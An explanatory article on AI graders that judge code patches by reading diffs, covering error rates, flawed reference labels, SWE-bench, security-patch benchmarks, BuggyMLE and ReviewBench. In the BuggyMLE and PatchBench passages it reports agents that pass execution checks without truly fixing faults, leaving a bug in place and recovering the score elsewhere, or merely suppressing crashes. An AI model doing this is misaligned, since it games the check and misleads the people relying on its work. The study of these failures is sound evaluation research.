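# AI graders that judge code changes by reading the diff: how they err, compared with compilers, tests and human reviewers

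## What a diff-reading grader sees, and what it stands in for

A diff-reading grader is a language model that judges a patch, which is a proposed change to a program, without compiling or running the program. It reads the patch as a diff, which shows the lines removed, the lines added, and a few unchanged lines around them. It also reads a description of the problem the patch should solve, then returns either a score or a verdict on whether the patch is correct.

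Diff-reading graders are a form of what researchers call LLM-as-a-judge, in which a large language model (LLM) evaluates work that a person or another model produced. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) dates the first use of this practice in software engineering to 2023 and attributes its growth to models producing far more code than people can check. Developers already checked changes with compilers, test suites and human reviewers. A grader stands in for one or more of these but works from less information than any of them.

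### The text of a change

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug in the two validators that decide which usernames are acceptable. Both let through a name that ended in a line break. The project's developers merged a fix that changes one line in each validator, and OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reprints it. With the error messages cut short, it looks like this:

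```diff
--- a/django/contrib/auth/validators.py
+++ b/django/contrib/auth/validators.py
@@ -7,7 +7,7 @@
 
 @deconstructible
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
     message = _(
         'Enter [...]
         'numbers, [...]
@@ -17,7 +17,7 @@
 
 @deconstructible
 class UnicodeUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
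-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
     message = _(
         'Enter [...]
         'numbers, [...]
```

The top two lines name the file before and after the change. Below them, a minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign an added line, and a space a line that both versions share. The diff has two hunks, each a contiguous block of changed lines with the unchanged lines around them. Each hunk opens with a header between @ signs. The header `-7,7 +7,7` means the hunk covers seven lines starting at line 7 of the old file and seven lines starting at line 7 of the new one. Git, the version-control program, can also print the enclosing function's name there.

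The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`. In Python's regular expressions, `$` matches at the end of a text but also just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the end.

Each hunk shows three unchanged lines on either side of the change, the default in GNU's *Unified Format*. The program that applies diffs typically needs at least that many to work properly, but a person or a model trying to understand the change may need more. In the Django diff, the two patterns are identical, although one validator should accept only English letters and the other should accept letters from any alphabet. The difference comes from a setting two lines below the end of each hunk, so the diff doesn't show it.

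### Compilers, tests and reviewers

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run. It takes all of the program's source files, with the change applied, and the libraries they use, and returns either a built program or a list of errors, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. A successful build means that the parts fit together, but it is no evidence that the program does what anyone wanted, because the compiler isn't given the bug report. Python checks less in advance than languages such as Java or Rust. It catches malformed syntax when it loads a file, but an undefined name causes an error only when the line containing it runs.

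A test suite runs the program on inputs that developers chose and compares the results with what they expected. For the Django bug, a test could give each validator a username ending in a line break and require an error. Each test's pass or fail is direct evidence of the program's behaviour, but only for the chosen inputs.

Tests can catch errors that compiling misses. If the Django fix had used a lowercase `\z`, Python would still load the file normally, because the pattern is just a string until the program uses it. The test would then fail on Python releases before 3.14, which don't support `\z` and raise an error when they process the pattern.

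Human reviewers read the change too, but they also draw on their knowledge of the project. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a senior engineer handles an unfamiliar bug. The engineer reads the issue, traces the code involved, looks at how the project handles similar cases, and lists what a good fix must do. The engineer judges the patch only after these steps, and then approves it, rejects it or requests changes, usually with comments. The paper compares a model that judges a patch without access to the codebase to a reviewer who reads only the diff and the issue title.

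### How SWE-bench labels a patch

Measuring how often a grader errs requires a reference label, which is a verdict to compare with the grader's. Many researchers take their labels from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for models that fix software. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the project) that resolved it.

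Jimenez and colleagues split every pull request in two. The edits to test files became the tests, and the rest became the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers merged. They then ran the tests with and without this patch and kept two lists. Fail-to-pass tests fail without the patch and pass with it, while pass-to-pass tests pass both times. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the first list checks that a model's patch solves the issue and the second checks that it has broken nothing else. The model is given the issue and the code, but not the tests.

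The grading of a new patch runs as follows:

1. The harness, the program that runs the evaluation, resets the project to its state before the developers' fix and installs it in an environment for that release.
2. It applies the developers' changes to the test files.
3. It applies the candidate patch. If the patch does not fit, the harness removes unnecessary context lines, recalculates the line numbers and tries again.
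4. It runs the tests and records the status of each.
5. It marks the issue as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure.

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a half-finished fix, a fix that breaks something else and an attempt with no valid patch all count as the same failure, with no partial credit. However, Jimenez and colleagues scored a patch that does not apply as zero, whereas SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* now lists it as an error, separate from patches whose tests ran and failed. Whether such patches belong to the pool of wrong patches therefore depends on which count a researcher uses.

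Problems have a median of one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so the label often depends on a single test of the new behaviour.

OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench later had software developers screen the problems for vague issues and unfair tests, and in 2024 released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this subset in February 2026, partly because the solutions had appeared in models' training data. Seven months later, Li (2026) still used it as a source of reference labels for a study of graders, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors to SWE-bench that cover Java and other languages, interface bugs with images, and longer tasks.

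### What the grader receives and returns

He and colleagues write an LLM judge of any kind as a function:

$$E(T, C, X, R) \rightarrow (Y, \mathcal{E}, F)$$

Here *T* is the type of evaluation (one candidate alone, a pair, or a longer list to rank), *C* the criteria, *X* the item being evaluated and *R* an optional reference. The function returns a result *Y* and, if the designer wants them, an explanation and feedback for improving the item. In a diff-reading grader, *X* is the diff, and the criteria may be just the text of the issue.

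The choice of *R* matters. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) distinguish reference-free graders from reference-aware ones. Most issues have more than one good solution, and a correct patch may look nothing like the developers' own, so they prefer to give the grader the hidden tests rather than the reference patch. Their grader reads the patch beside one test at a time and predicts whether that test would pass. If it predicts that any test would fail, the whole patch counts as a failure.

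Another aid is a rubric, a written list of requirements that a correct patch for one task must meet. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, describes a process in which a model drafts a rubric from the bug description and the reference patch. Two developers then correct the draft, for example by deleting requirements that only describe how the reference patch works. The Zed code editor has a simpler prompt file, *judge_prompt.hbs*, which takes only a diff and a list of criteria.

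| Grader | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Project name, issue, patch | RESOLVED or NOT_RESOLVED, with a probability |
| Yadavally and colleagues | Patch, one hidden test | Predicted pass or fail, with a confidence from 0 to 100 |
| Shi and colleagues | Bug description, patch, rubric | Reasoning, VALID or INVALID, a short justification |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Patch, rubric with weighted requirements | Pass or fail per requirement, combined into a score from 0 to 1 |
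| *judge_prompt.hbs* | Diff, criteria | Analysis hunk by hunk, a whole-number score from 0 to 5 |

None of these graders runs anything. Their designers also instruct them to take a particular attitude. Zed's developers told the model to "Be suspicious of the changes because they were generated by an LLM" and to lower the score for any change the criteria do not mention. They later replaced the abstract score with a count of the criteria a change meets, when Antonio Scandurra and others reworked the prompts.

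### Why people use graders, and for what

Before a project's tests can run, someone has to reconstruct its environment, and an old project may depend on library versions that no longer install. Jimenez and colleagues reconstructed the environments by hand for each release of each project. They started with 93,139 pull requests, of which 11,407 had been merged, resolved an issue and touched test files. Only 2,294 of those also installed and had at least one test go from failing to passing. Models can now do some of this work, though in *SWE-Factory* (2025) an automated pipeline running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, produced usable tasks for only 269 of 671 issues. Yadavally and colleagues, at Amazon's cloud division, consider it impossible to set up test environments for industrial code in general.

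Often no relevant test exists for a code change. An AI grader can still judge the change, because it needs only the text of the diff. Otherwise, someone must write a test or a reviewer must read the patch, and Shi and colleagues describe manual assessment as slow and expensive to scale.

Tests also leave out things that people care about. Shi and colleagues give an example rubric for a C++ bug in which the program reads an uninitialized variable. Almost any initial value would stop the error report, but the rubric requires the value that means "unset", and it requires the change to be in the class definition, not in a workaround inside the test. A test that checks only for the error report would pass even if the patch met neither requirement. A failed test also doesn't show how close the patch came, which is one reason Raghavendra and colleagues want a graded score.

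Benchmark designers use graders for scoring. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of Linux kernel crashes, checks whether the crash recurs and also uses an LLM judge, because a patch can stop a crash and still leave the error handling wrong. Li considers a team comparing a new version of its coding agent with the old one before release. Raghavendra and colleagues consider using a grader to pick the best of several candidate patches, and using its score as the reward when training a model by reinforcement learning. In code review, the system in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) uses a grader in production to filter out poor patches before they take up engineers' time.

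### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance occurs when the grader calls a wrong patch correct. The Django fix with the lowercase `\z` is easy to accept by mistake because it edits the right two lines, and `\z` marks the very end of a text in Perl and Ruby. The diff doesn't show which Python release the project runs on. In a compiled language, a wrong patch might not even build, for instance because it calls a function that doesn't exist, and the diff's three lines of context would seldom show that.

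A false rejection occurs when the grader calls a correct patch wrong. Suppose the fix that Django's developers merged, with `\Z` in both places, had also corrected a spelling mistake in a comment in another file. Comments don't affect how the program runs, so the patch would still solve the issue and pass all the tests. A grader might still reject it because the spelling correction is an unrelated edit, a change that the task did not ask for and the fix does not need.

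That rejection is a mistake if the question is whether the patch solves the issue. But a maintainer who wants every patch to do only one thing might reasonably reject it too. Before researchers can count a grader's errors, they have to decide whether the reference label records that a patch solves the issue or that a maintainer would accept it.

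## Measuring a grader's errors against tests and human reviewers

To measure a grader's errors, researchers run it on patches that already have reference labels and count how often it accepts or rejects correct patches and how often it accepts or rejects wrong ones. The reference label determines whether a patch counts as correct or wrong, so labeling mistakes distort the measured error rate.

### Formulas

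Let *CA* and *CR* be the numbers of correct patches that the grader accepts and rejects, and *WA* and *WR* the numbers of wrong patches that it accepts and rejects. The two error rates are:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{WA}{WA + WR} \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = \frac{CR}{CA + CR}$$

Neither rate means much alone. A grader that accepts every patch has a false rejection rate of 0, but its false acceptance rate is 100%. The Youden index combines the two:

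$$J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$$

A perfect grader scores 1, and a grader that accepts everything or flips a coin scores 0. A negative score means the grader accepts wrong patches at a higher rate than correct ones.

Someone who is about to use an accepted patch wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That is the grader's precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{CA}{CA + WA}$$

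Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \qquad p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of patches on which the raters agree. If one rater accepts a share *a* of the patches and the other a share *b*, then $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both gave verdicts at random at those rates. Kappa is symmetric between the raters, so it also suits two human reviewers when neither is the authority. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.75 for validating an AI judge that scores code reviews.

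Papers often report recall (also called sensitivity), which is one minus the false rejection rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false acceptance rate. In work on patch benchmarks, "false positive" usually means a wrong patch that passed, which is a false acceptance, but in work on code review tools it usually means a warning about code that is fine, which is closer to a false rejection.

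### One grader, two pools

Suppose a grader has a false acceptance rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 20%, and it reads two pools of 1,000 patches each. In the first pool, 60% of the patches are correct, perhaps because a strong model wrote them. In the second, only 20% are correct.

| | 600 of 1,000 correct | 200 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches accepted | 480 | 160 |
| Correct patches rejected | 120 | 40 |
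| Wrong patches accepted | 160 | 320 |
| Wrong patches rejected | 240 | 480 |
| Precision | 480 / 640 = 75% | 160 / 480 = 33% |
| Agreement with the label | 72% | 64% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Youden index | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The grader makes errors at the same rates in both pools, but three quarters of the patches it accepts are correct in one and only a third in the other. With many wrong patches in the pool, even a fixed 40% of them outnumbers the correct patches that get through. In general, if a share π of the patches is correct:

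$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1 - \text{false rejection rate})}{\pi(1 - \text{false rejection rate}) + (1 - \pi)(\text{false acceptance rate})}$$

A precision figure from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on another project until someone estimates what share of that project's patches are correct. Kappa also depends on the pool. In the first pool, the grader accepts 64% of patches and 60% are labeled correct, so chance agreement is 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.528. Observed agreement is 0.72, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528), or 0.41.

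Raw agreement can mislead. In the second pool, a program that rejects every patch would agree with the label 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the grader, but its kappa and Youden index would both be 0.

Changing the share of correct patches doesn't by itself change the two error rates, so they are the better figures to apply from one study to another. They can still change if the patches become harder to judge.

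### How a label's mistakes end up in the grader's score

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, describes two ways an automatic check can be wrong. A lenient check passes incomplete patches, such as one that blocks a known attack but not its variants. A strict check rejects correct patches that differ from the expected fix. If a lenient check supplies the reference labels, a grader that correctly rejects an incomplete patch is counted as wrongly rejecting it. If a strict check supplies them, a grader that correctly accepts an unexpected fix is counted as wrongly accepting it.

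Suppose a flawless grader judges 600 correct and 400 wrong patches, and its verdicts are scored against test results. If the tests are too weak and pass 100 of the wrong patches, 700 patches are labeled correct. The grader rightly rejects 100 of those, so its measured false rejection rate is 100/700, or 14%. If instead the tests are too strict and fail 60 of the correct patches, 460 patches are labeled wrong. The grader rightly accepts 60 of those, so its measured false acceptance rate is 60/460, or 13%.

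The problem is worse when the grader and the tests make the same mistakes. A grader that accepts the same 100 wrong patches as the weak tests gets a perfect score, even though both accepted a quarter of all the wrong patches. Researchers sometimes have a second model re-examine the labels that a grader disputes, but this doesn't catch shared mistakes, because the grader doesn't dispute those labels.

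### Tests that pass wrong patches

An issue reported in Seaborn, a Python charting library, was that its curve-fitting function, PolyFit, couldn't handle missing data. An AI agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the developers' test, which blanked out whole rows of a table so that the x and y values were always missing together, but it crashed when a value was missing from x alone.

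In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this case by having a language model write extra tests for SWE-bench problems. They ran the reference patch and the agents' patches on the new tests. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the researchers decided by hand whether the original tests had been inadequate. They found 36 problems with insufficient tests. Together with mistakes in the program that reads the test logs, these had caused 345 wrong patches to be marked as passing in two subsets of SWE-bench. In one log-reading mistake, a Django test's output ran over two lines, and SWE-bench recorded the second line, "Regression for #9362", as the name of the test.

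A careful reader could reject the seaborn patch because the diff contains the line that raises the error. If a grader did so, scoring it against the original test would count that as a false rejection.

Security patches show the problem on a larger scale. Benchmarks of security repair often run a proof of concept, an input known to trigger the flaw, and pass a patch if the program no longer crashes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compared this check with stronger ones, using 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C or C++, Go and Rust. Each bug came with the tests that the project's developers added with their own fix.

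Their harness took every AI-written patch through four steps. It built the program, ran the proof of concept ten times to catch crashes that happen only sometimes, ran the project's existing tests, and finally added the developers' new tests and ran the suite again. They tried three generations of Anthropic's Claude models:

| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
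|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

For Opus 4.7, that means 101 of the 112 patches stopped the crash, and 68 of those also passed the developers' new tests. With the new tests as the reference, the crash check accepted 33 of the 44 patches that failed, a false acceptance rate of 75%. Its precision is still 67% because most of the patches were good. It accepted all 68 good patches, so its Youden index is 0.25. The existing tests hardly helped, since nearly every patch passed them.

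A bug in PHP, a programming language for websites, shows how the crash check can miss a faulty patch. PHP's `range()` function builds a list of values between two endpoints. Given a number and an empty array, it treated both as text and crashed. The developers corrected the condition that sorts the inputs into types. Le and colleagues compare this fix with a defensive patch that checks the types just before the dangerous step and raises an error unless both are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. However, the defensive patch rejects mixed inputs such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' new test checks that call. A grader reading the defensive diff would need to know PHP's rules for mixed inputs to see that the sensible-looking safety check is wrong.

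Crash checks are also close to useless for comparing the best agents. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, which checks patches this way. The paper warns that some of those patches may only suppress the crash and others may reproduce fixes the model had memorized.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of the developers' own tests may also be incomplete or too narrow. They treat a pass as evidence that a patch matches the maintainers' intent, not as proof that it is correct.

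### Maintainers as the reference

An alternative is to ask a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The patches covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

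The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved each patch or requested changes, and when they requested changes, they gave a main reason: the patch failed at its core task, broke other code, or had poor code quality. The researchers removed leftover debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

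The researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. On this second look, the maintainers approved only about 68% of them, which implies that around 15 should not have been merged, at least not as they stood. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste. On a separate scale of progress towards a mergeable patch, the merged patches averaged about 90%.

To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of problems, its adjusted score is 50%. With this adjustment, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than their SWE-bench test scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

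The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches about as often as they reject merged human ones, and there are reasons to doubt that. A maintainer might recognize a patch already in the project, which would raise the 68%. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally accompany a review. But the result held when the researchers counted as acceptable any patch rated more than 80% of the way to a merge, so objections to minor details are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

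Those 24 points are not the tests' false acceptance rate, because many refusals were about code quality, and a badly written patch can still solve the issue. Only the refusals for a failed core task or for broken code suggest that the tests passed a patch that doesn't work.

The researchers also checked briefly for the opposite error, in which tests reject a valid patch. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found this error in only one issue. The sample was not random, and even in a random sample of 27 issues, one case would be compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

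Another weakness of human labels is that reviewers without a shared rubric often disagree, as Shi and colleagues found at Google. Written review comments can also miss faults. Kumar used human comments on 350 pull requests as the reference and found that eight leading models, reading only the diff, detected 15% to 31% of the issues people had flagged. This method gives a model no credit for finding a real fault that no human mentioned.

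### Tests that fail correct patches

Le and colleagues found a correct patch that failed for a reason unrelated to the fix. An AI agent had fixed the root cause of a vulnerability in Fiber, a Go framework for building websites, as the maintainers had. As instructed, it then extended an existing test to cover the fix, which meant adding an import line to the test file.

The maintainers' diff to the same file renamed the same test, rewrote its body and added the same import. Git applies a diff by finding the old lines listed in it, but the agent had already replaced them. Neither hunk applied, so Git rejected the whole diff. The maintainers' test never ran, and the harness recorded a failure.

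Clashes of this kind affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run of the researchers' dataset. They recommend restoring every file that the maintainers' test diff touches before applying the diff, and recording any remaining clash as a harness error instead of a failed patch. They note that SWE-bench also applies its test changes as a plain diff, without handling such conflicts. Agents that diligently write tests run into these clashes more often than others, so the mislabelled patches are not a random sample.

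A test can also be too strict by design. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks in 2026 and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter read each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents with access to the project ran tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task, forming a view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference patch before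 consulting the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

OpenAI sorts the faults into four main groups:

- Overly strict tests demand details of implementation that the task never mentions, so many working solutions fail.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
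- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass.

Strict tests make a grader look too lenient. If it accepts a working solution that fails the tests only because a function has an unexpected name, that counts as a false acceptance. Low-coverage tests make the grader look too strict. The engineers and the agents differed most on low coverage, which the engineers named as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

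OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and has withdrawn its recommendation. The real share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. But a broken task doesn't give every patch a wrong label. Models pass 80.3% of the tasks, more than the 66% to 73% that the reviews did not find broken, so they must pass some of the broken ones.

According to OpenAI, some tests are too strict because developers write them to check one particular change in a pull request, often after a long discussion, rather than to define what any acceptable solution must do. SWE-bench Verified had already been screened for unfair tests, which may be why the maintainers' small sample included only one valid patch that failed the tests.

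Tests can also go out of date. *ContraFix* (2026), a paper on repairing vulnerabilities, attributes some mismatches in the PatchEval benchmark to outdated test expectations and changes in the software environment. It reports these cases separately and doesn't count them as successful repairs.

### BuggyMLE: a judge with the answer key

Researchers can avoid some of these doubts by planting the bugs themselves. In *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent inserted faults into working machine-learning projects, and another agent tried to repair each project without seeing the original. The researchers kept the original code, so they knew where every fault was. They had also measured how much damage each fault did by running the original project with only that fault added.

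Repairs were graded in two ways. The execution check runs the repaired project and compares its score, such as accuracy on held-out data, with the clean project's. In the benchmark, a repair must recover at least 99% of the clean score. A language model then reads the code and judges whether the agent has removed the faults or only hidden their symptoms.

In a large experiment on 200 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each patch fixed the real faults and whether the repair was sound, without running any code. It received three diffs (clean to repaired, faulty to repaired and clean to faulty), each cut off at 50,000 characters. It also received a report that explained how each fault that mattered worked and what its effect was, and listed the planted changes that had turned out to be harmless. Few graders that read diffs get this much help, so its verdicts are probably better than those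 of a grader that has only an issue and a patch.

Execution results and the judge's verdicts often differed. In projects with ten planted hunks, 69% of Claude Opus 5's repairs recovered the clean score, but only 53% also passed the judge's check that the faults were gone. With a looser threshold for recovery, the figures were 98% and 78%. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered the score in 14 of the 22 projects in the benchmark's ten-bug tier and fully repaired 3.

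Wu and colleagues' main explanation is that the execution check is too weak. A strong agent can leave one fault in place and make up the lost score by improving the model elsewhere. When a project had only one bug, the two checks nearly always agreed, because the agent had to fix the bug to recover the score. An execution check can be even weaker if it runs the code on the wrong data. With one planted fault, which shifted the labels by one position, the model still scored 0.953 on the validation data, which the agent could check itself, but its score on the hidden test data fell to 0.017.

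The judge could also be rejecting good repairs, and this error would compound in the ten-bug tier. A project there counts as fully repaired only if the judge, a smaller model called Claude Haiku 5.5 that checks each fault separately, approves all ten fixes. If it wrongly rejected 5% of real fixes, independently of one another, an agent that had fixed all ten bugs would get all ten approvals only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). An error of that size is too small to explain the whole gap between 14 and 3 projects, but some of the gap could come from the judge.

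There were also disagreements in the opposite direction. One of the researchers' own small models, trained only on hard tasks, attempted the 22 projects with a single bug. The judge marked the bug as fixed in 13 of them, but only 5 counted as full repairs. The other 8 missed another requirement, such as recovering the project's score. The judge may still have been right about the bug in those 8, but anyone who took "the bug is fixed" to mean "the project works" would have accepted 8 incomplete repairs.

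The researchers got a third result from a cruder check of whether the planted lines had disappeared from the projects Claude Sonnet 5 repaired. All the planted lines were gone for 16% of the most realistic bugs and for 27% to 28% of the rest. The judge had marked 47% of the bugs in the five-bug tier and 39% in the ten-bug tier as fixed by that model. Line matching is a strict standard, because an agent that corrects a faulty value but leaves the planted comment above it gets credit for only a partial fix. Comparing the two counts therefore can't show which of the judge's approvals were mistaken.

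A human check could measure the judge's errors, but the one in the paper tested whether the bugs were realistic. A machine-learning practitioner, without seeing the AI's ratings, rated how plausible 30 of the 222 distinct bugs were as honest mistakes. The practitioner found 27 plausible, and placed 27 of the 30 in the same band of realism as Claude Opus 5 had. Wu and colleagues present this as validation of their bug-level judgments, and it supports the claim that the bugs are realistic. But because the practitioner did not assess any repairs, the paper gives no false acceptance rate, false rejection rate or kappa for the judge against a human.

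### When AI tools supply part of the answer key

*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) presents GitHub's benchmark for AI code reviewers. It contains 219 pull requests from 187 public projects in 19 programming languages. An AI reviewer reads each pull request and reports the problems it finds. The benchmark then compares those findings with a list of known issues drawn from more than one source, which the paper calls "multi-source ground truth".

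GitHub collected candidate issues for the list from human reviewers, later changes to the code, analysis tools and AI models, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). It merged candidates that described the same problem, then assessed them all against a shared rubric. The benchmark's main measure is the share of known issues that a reviewer finds. Separate measures also count findings outside the list that an AI judge considers valid. "Precision" in ReviewBench is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real issues, which is different from the share of accepted patches that are correct.

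Human reviewers miss bugs, so if the list contains only their comments, a model that finds a bug they missed is marked as raising a false alarm. Adding AI findings to the list solves this problem, but it also biases the list towards bugs that AI models can find. Suppose the pull requests contain 100 real bugs, of which current models find the same 50. If people and other tools find 20 of the remaining bugs, the list has 70 entries. A new model that finds the same 50 then scores 71%, although it has missed half of the bugs, because the 30 that nobody found aren't counted. An AI judge that rules on the extra findings can't correct this, since it only sees problems that some reviewer has already reported.

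GitHub uses the benchmark to tune Copilot code review. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that, in a test with a budget of $3 per review, two models working together found 66.2% of the critical bugs, while the best single-model setup found 61.3%. The comparison is more trustworthy than either figure because both setups were scored against the same list of bugs. Even so, a tested model has an advantage if it resembles the models that helped write the list. The 66.2% also estimates only the share of listed critical bugs that Copilot's approach finds, and its share of all critical bugs could be much lower.

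Comparing these figures with Kumar's 15% to 31%, where the list came from people, can't show how much the AI-supplied entries matter, because the models, the pull requests and the severity of the issues also differ. GitHub could measure that directly by scoring the same reviewers twice, once on the full list and once on only the issues that came from people or from later fixes.

GitHub has one check outside the list. Before adopting a change to its AI reviewer, it tries the change on real users and uses the amount of human review still needed afterwards to estimate how much the reviewer misses. In one such trial, combining several runs of a model into one review raised this measure of recall by 13.6%. GitHub also counted how many comments in that trial had led developers to change their code, but it again relied on an AI model to decide which ones had.

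## Passing code that does not compile

A patch can fix the bug described in its issue and still leave a program that doesn't build. The compiler checks the whole program, while a diff-reading grader sees only a few lines of it. Most of what decides whether a patch builds lies outside those lines:

| For the patch to build | The grader would need to see |
|---|---|
| The diff must apply | The current file, because the diff's old lines have to match it |
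| The code must parse | Usually just the hunk, though a bracket may open or close outside it |
| Every name must exist | The import lines, the project's declarations and the libraries |
| The types must match | The declarations of the variables and functions that the new lines use |
| Callers must still fit | Every call to a function whose parameters or result changed |
| The libraries must offer what the code uses | The versions that the project installs |

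Parsing is the only one of these that a reader can usually check from the diff alone. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a patch in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mismatched two quotation marks, which a careful reader could spot. Callers are much harder to check. Suppose a patch adds a parameter to a function and updates the one call inside the hunk. If a file outside the diff still calls the function the old way, the build fails.

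### A fix that leaves an unused import

Go, a language widely used for server software, refuses to build a file that imports a package without using it. Suppose users report that a website rejects passwords ending in a space. The login code strips spaces from both ends of the password, so the fix is to stop doing that:

```diff
--- a/auth/login.go
+++ b/auth/login.go
@@ -84,7 +84,7 @@ func (s *Server) login(w http.ResponseWriter, r *http.Request) {
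 		return
 	}
 	name := r.FormValue("name")
-	password := strings.TrimSpace(r.FormValue("password"))
+	password := r.FormValue("password")
 	if !s.check(name, password) {
 		http.Error(w, "wrong name or password", http.StatusUnauthorized)
 		return
```

The new line is correct, and the variable keeps its name and type. But `TrimSpace` belongs to Go's `strings` package, which the file imports on line 9, 75 lines above the hunk. If the deleted call was the file's last use of that package, the compiler stops with an error:

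```
auth/login.go:9:2: "strings" imported and not used
```

A complete patch would have a second hunk that deletes the `strings` import on line 9, unless another function in the file still uses `strings`. In that case, deleting the import would break the build. The one-hunk diff can therefore be right or wrong depending on the rest of the file, and a grader that sees only the diff has to guess, however capable the model is. Showing it the whole `login` function wouldn't help, because the import is at the top of the file. Searching the file for `strings.` would show whether the import is still needed.

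The same mistake is harmless in Python and Java, which allow unused imports. Using a package without importing it stops a Go or Java program from compiling, and in Python it raises an error when the line runs.

### How often patches fail to build

Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM-Bench*, tested models on LLVM, a collection of compiler components with about 53 million lines of code. They gave 423 past issues to four models, each in nine set-ups. In six set-ups the model received excerpts from the code and wrote a patch, and in three it worked as an agent that could explore the project and run commands. The wrong patches divide as follows:

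| Outcome | Share of wrong patches |
|---|---|
| Did not apply | 64.2% |
| Applied but did not build | 17.9% |
| Built but did not solve the issue | 17.9% |

More than four fifths of the wrong patches failed before any test could run. About half of the wrong patches that applied also built. The paper's text gives this share as 17.88%, but the later categories in its breakdown add up to 17.88% of all wrong patches.

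LLVM is an extreme case because it is far larger than most projects and the models were cheaper ones, such as Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. But even the agents had this problem, with an average of 37% of their patches applying and 22% building.

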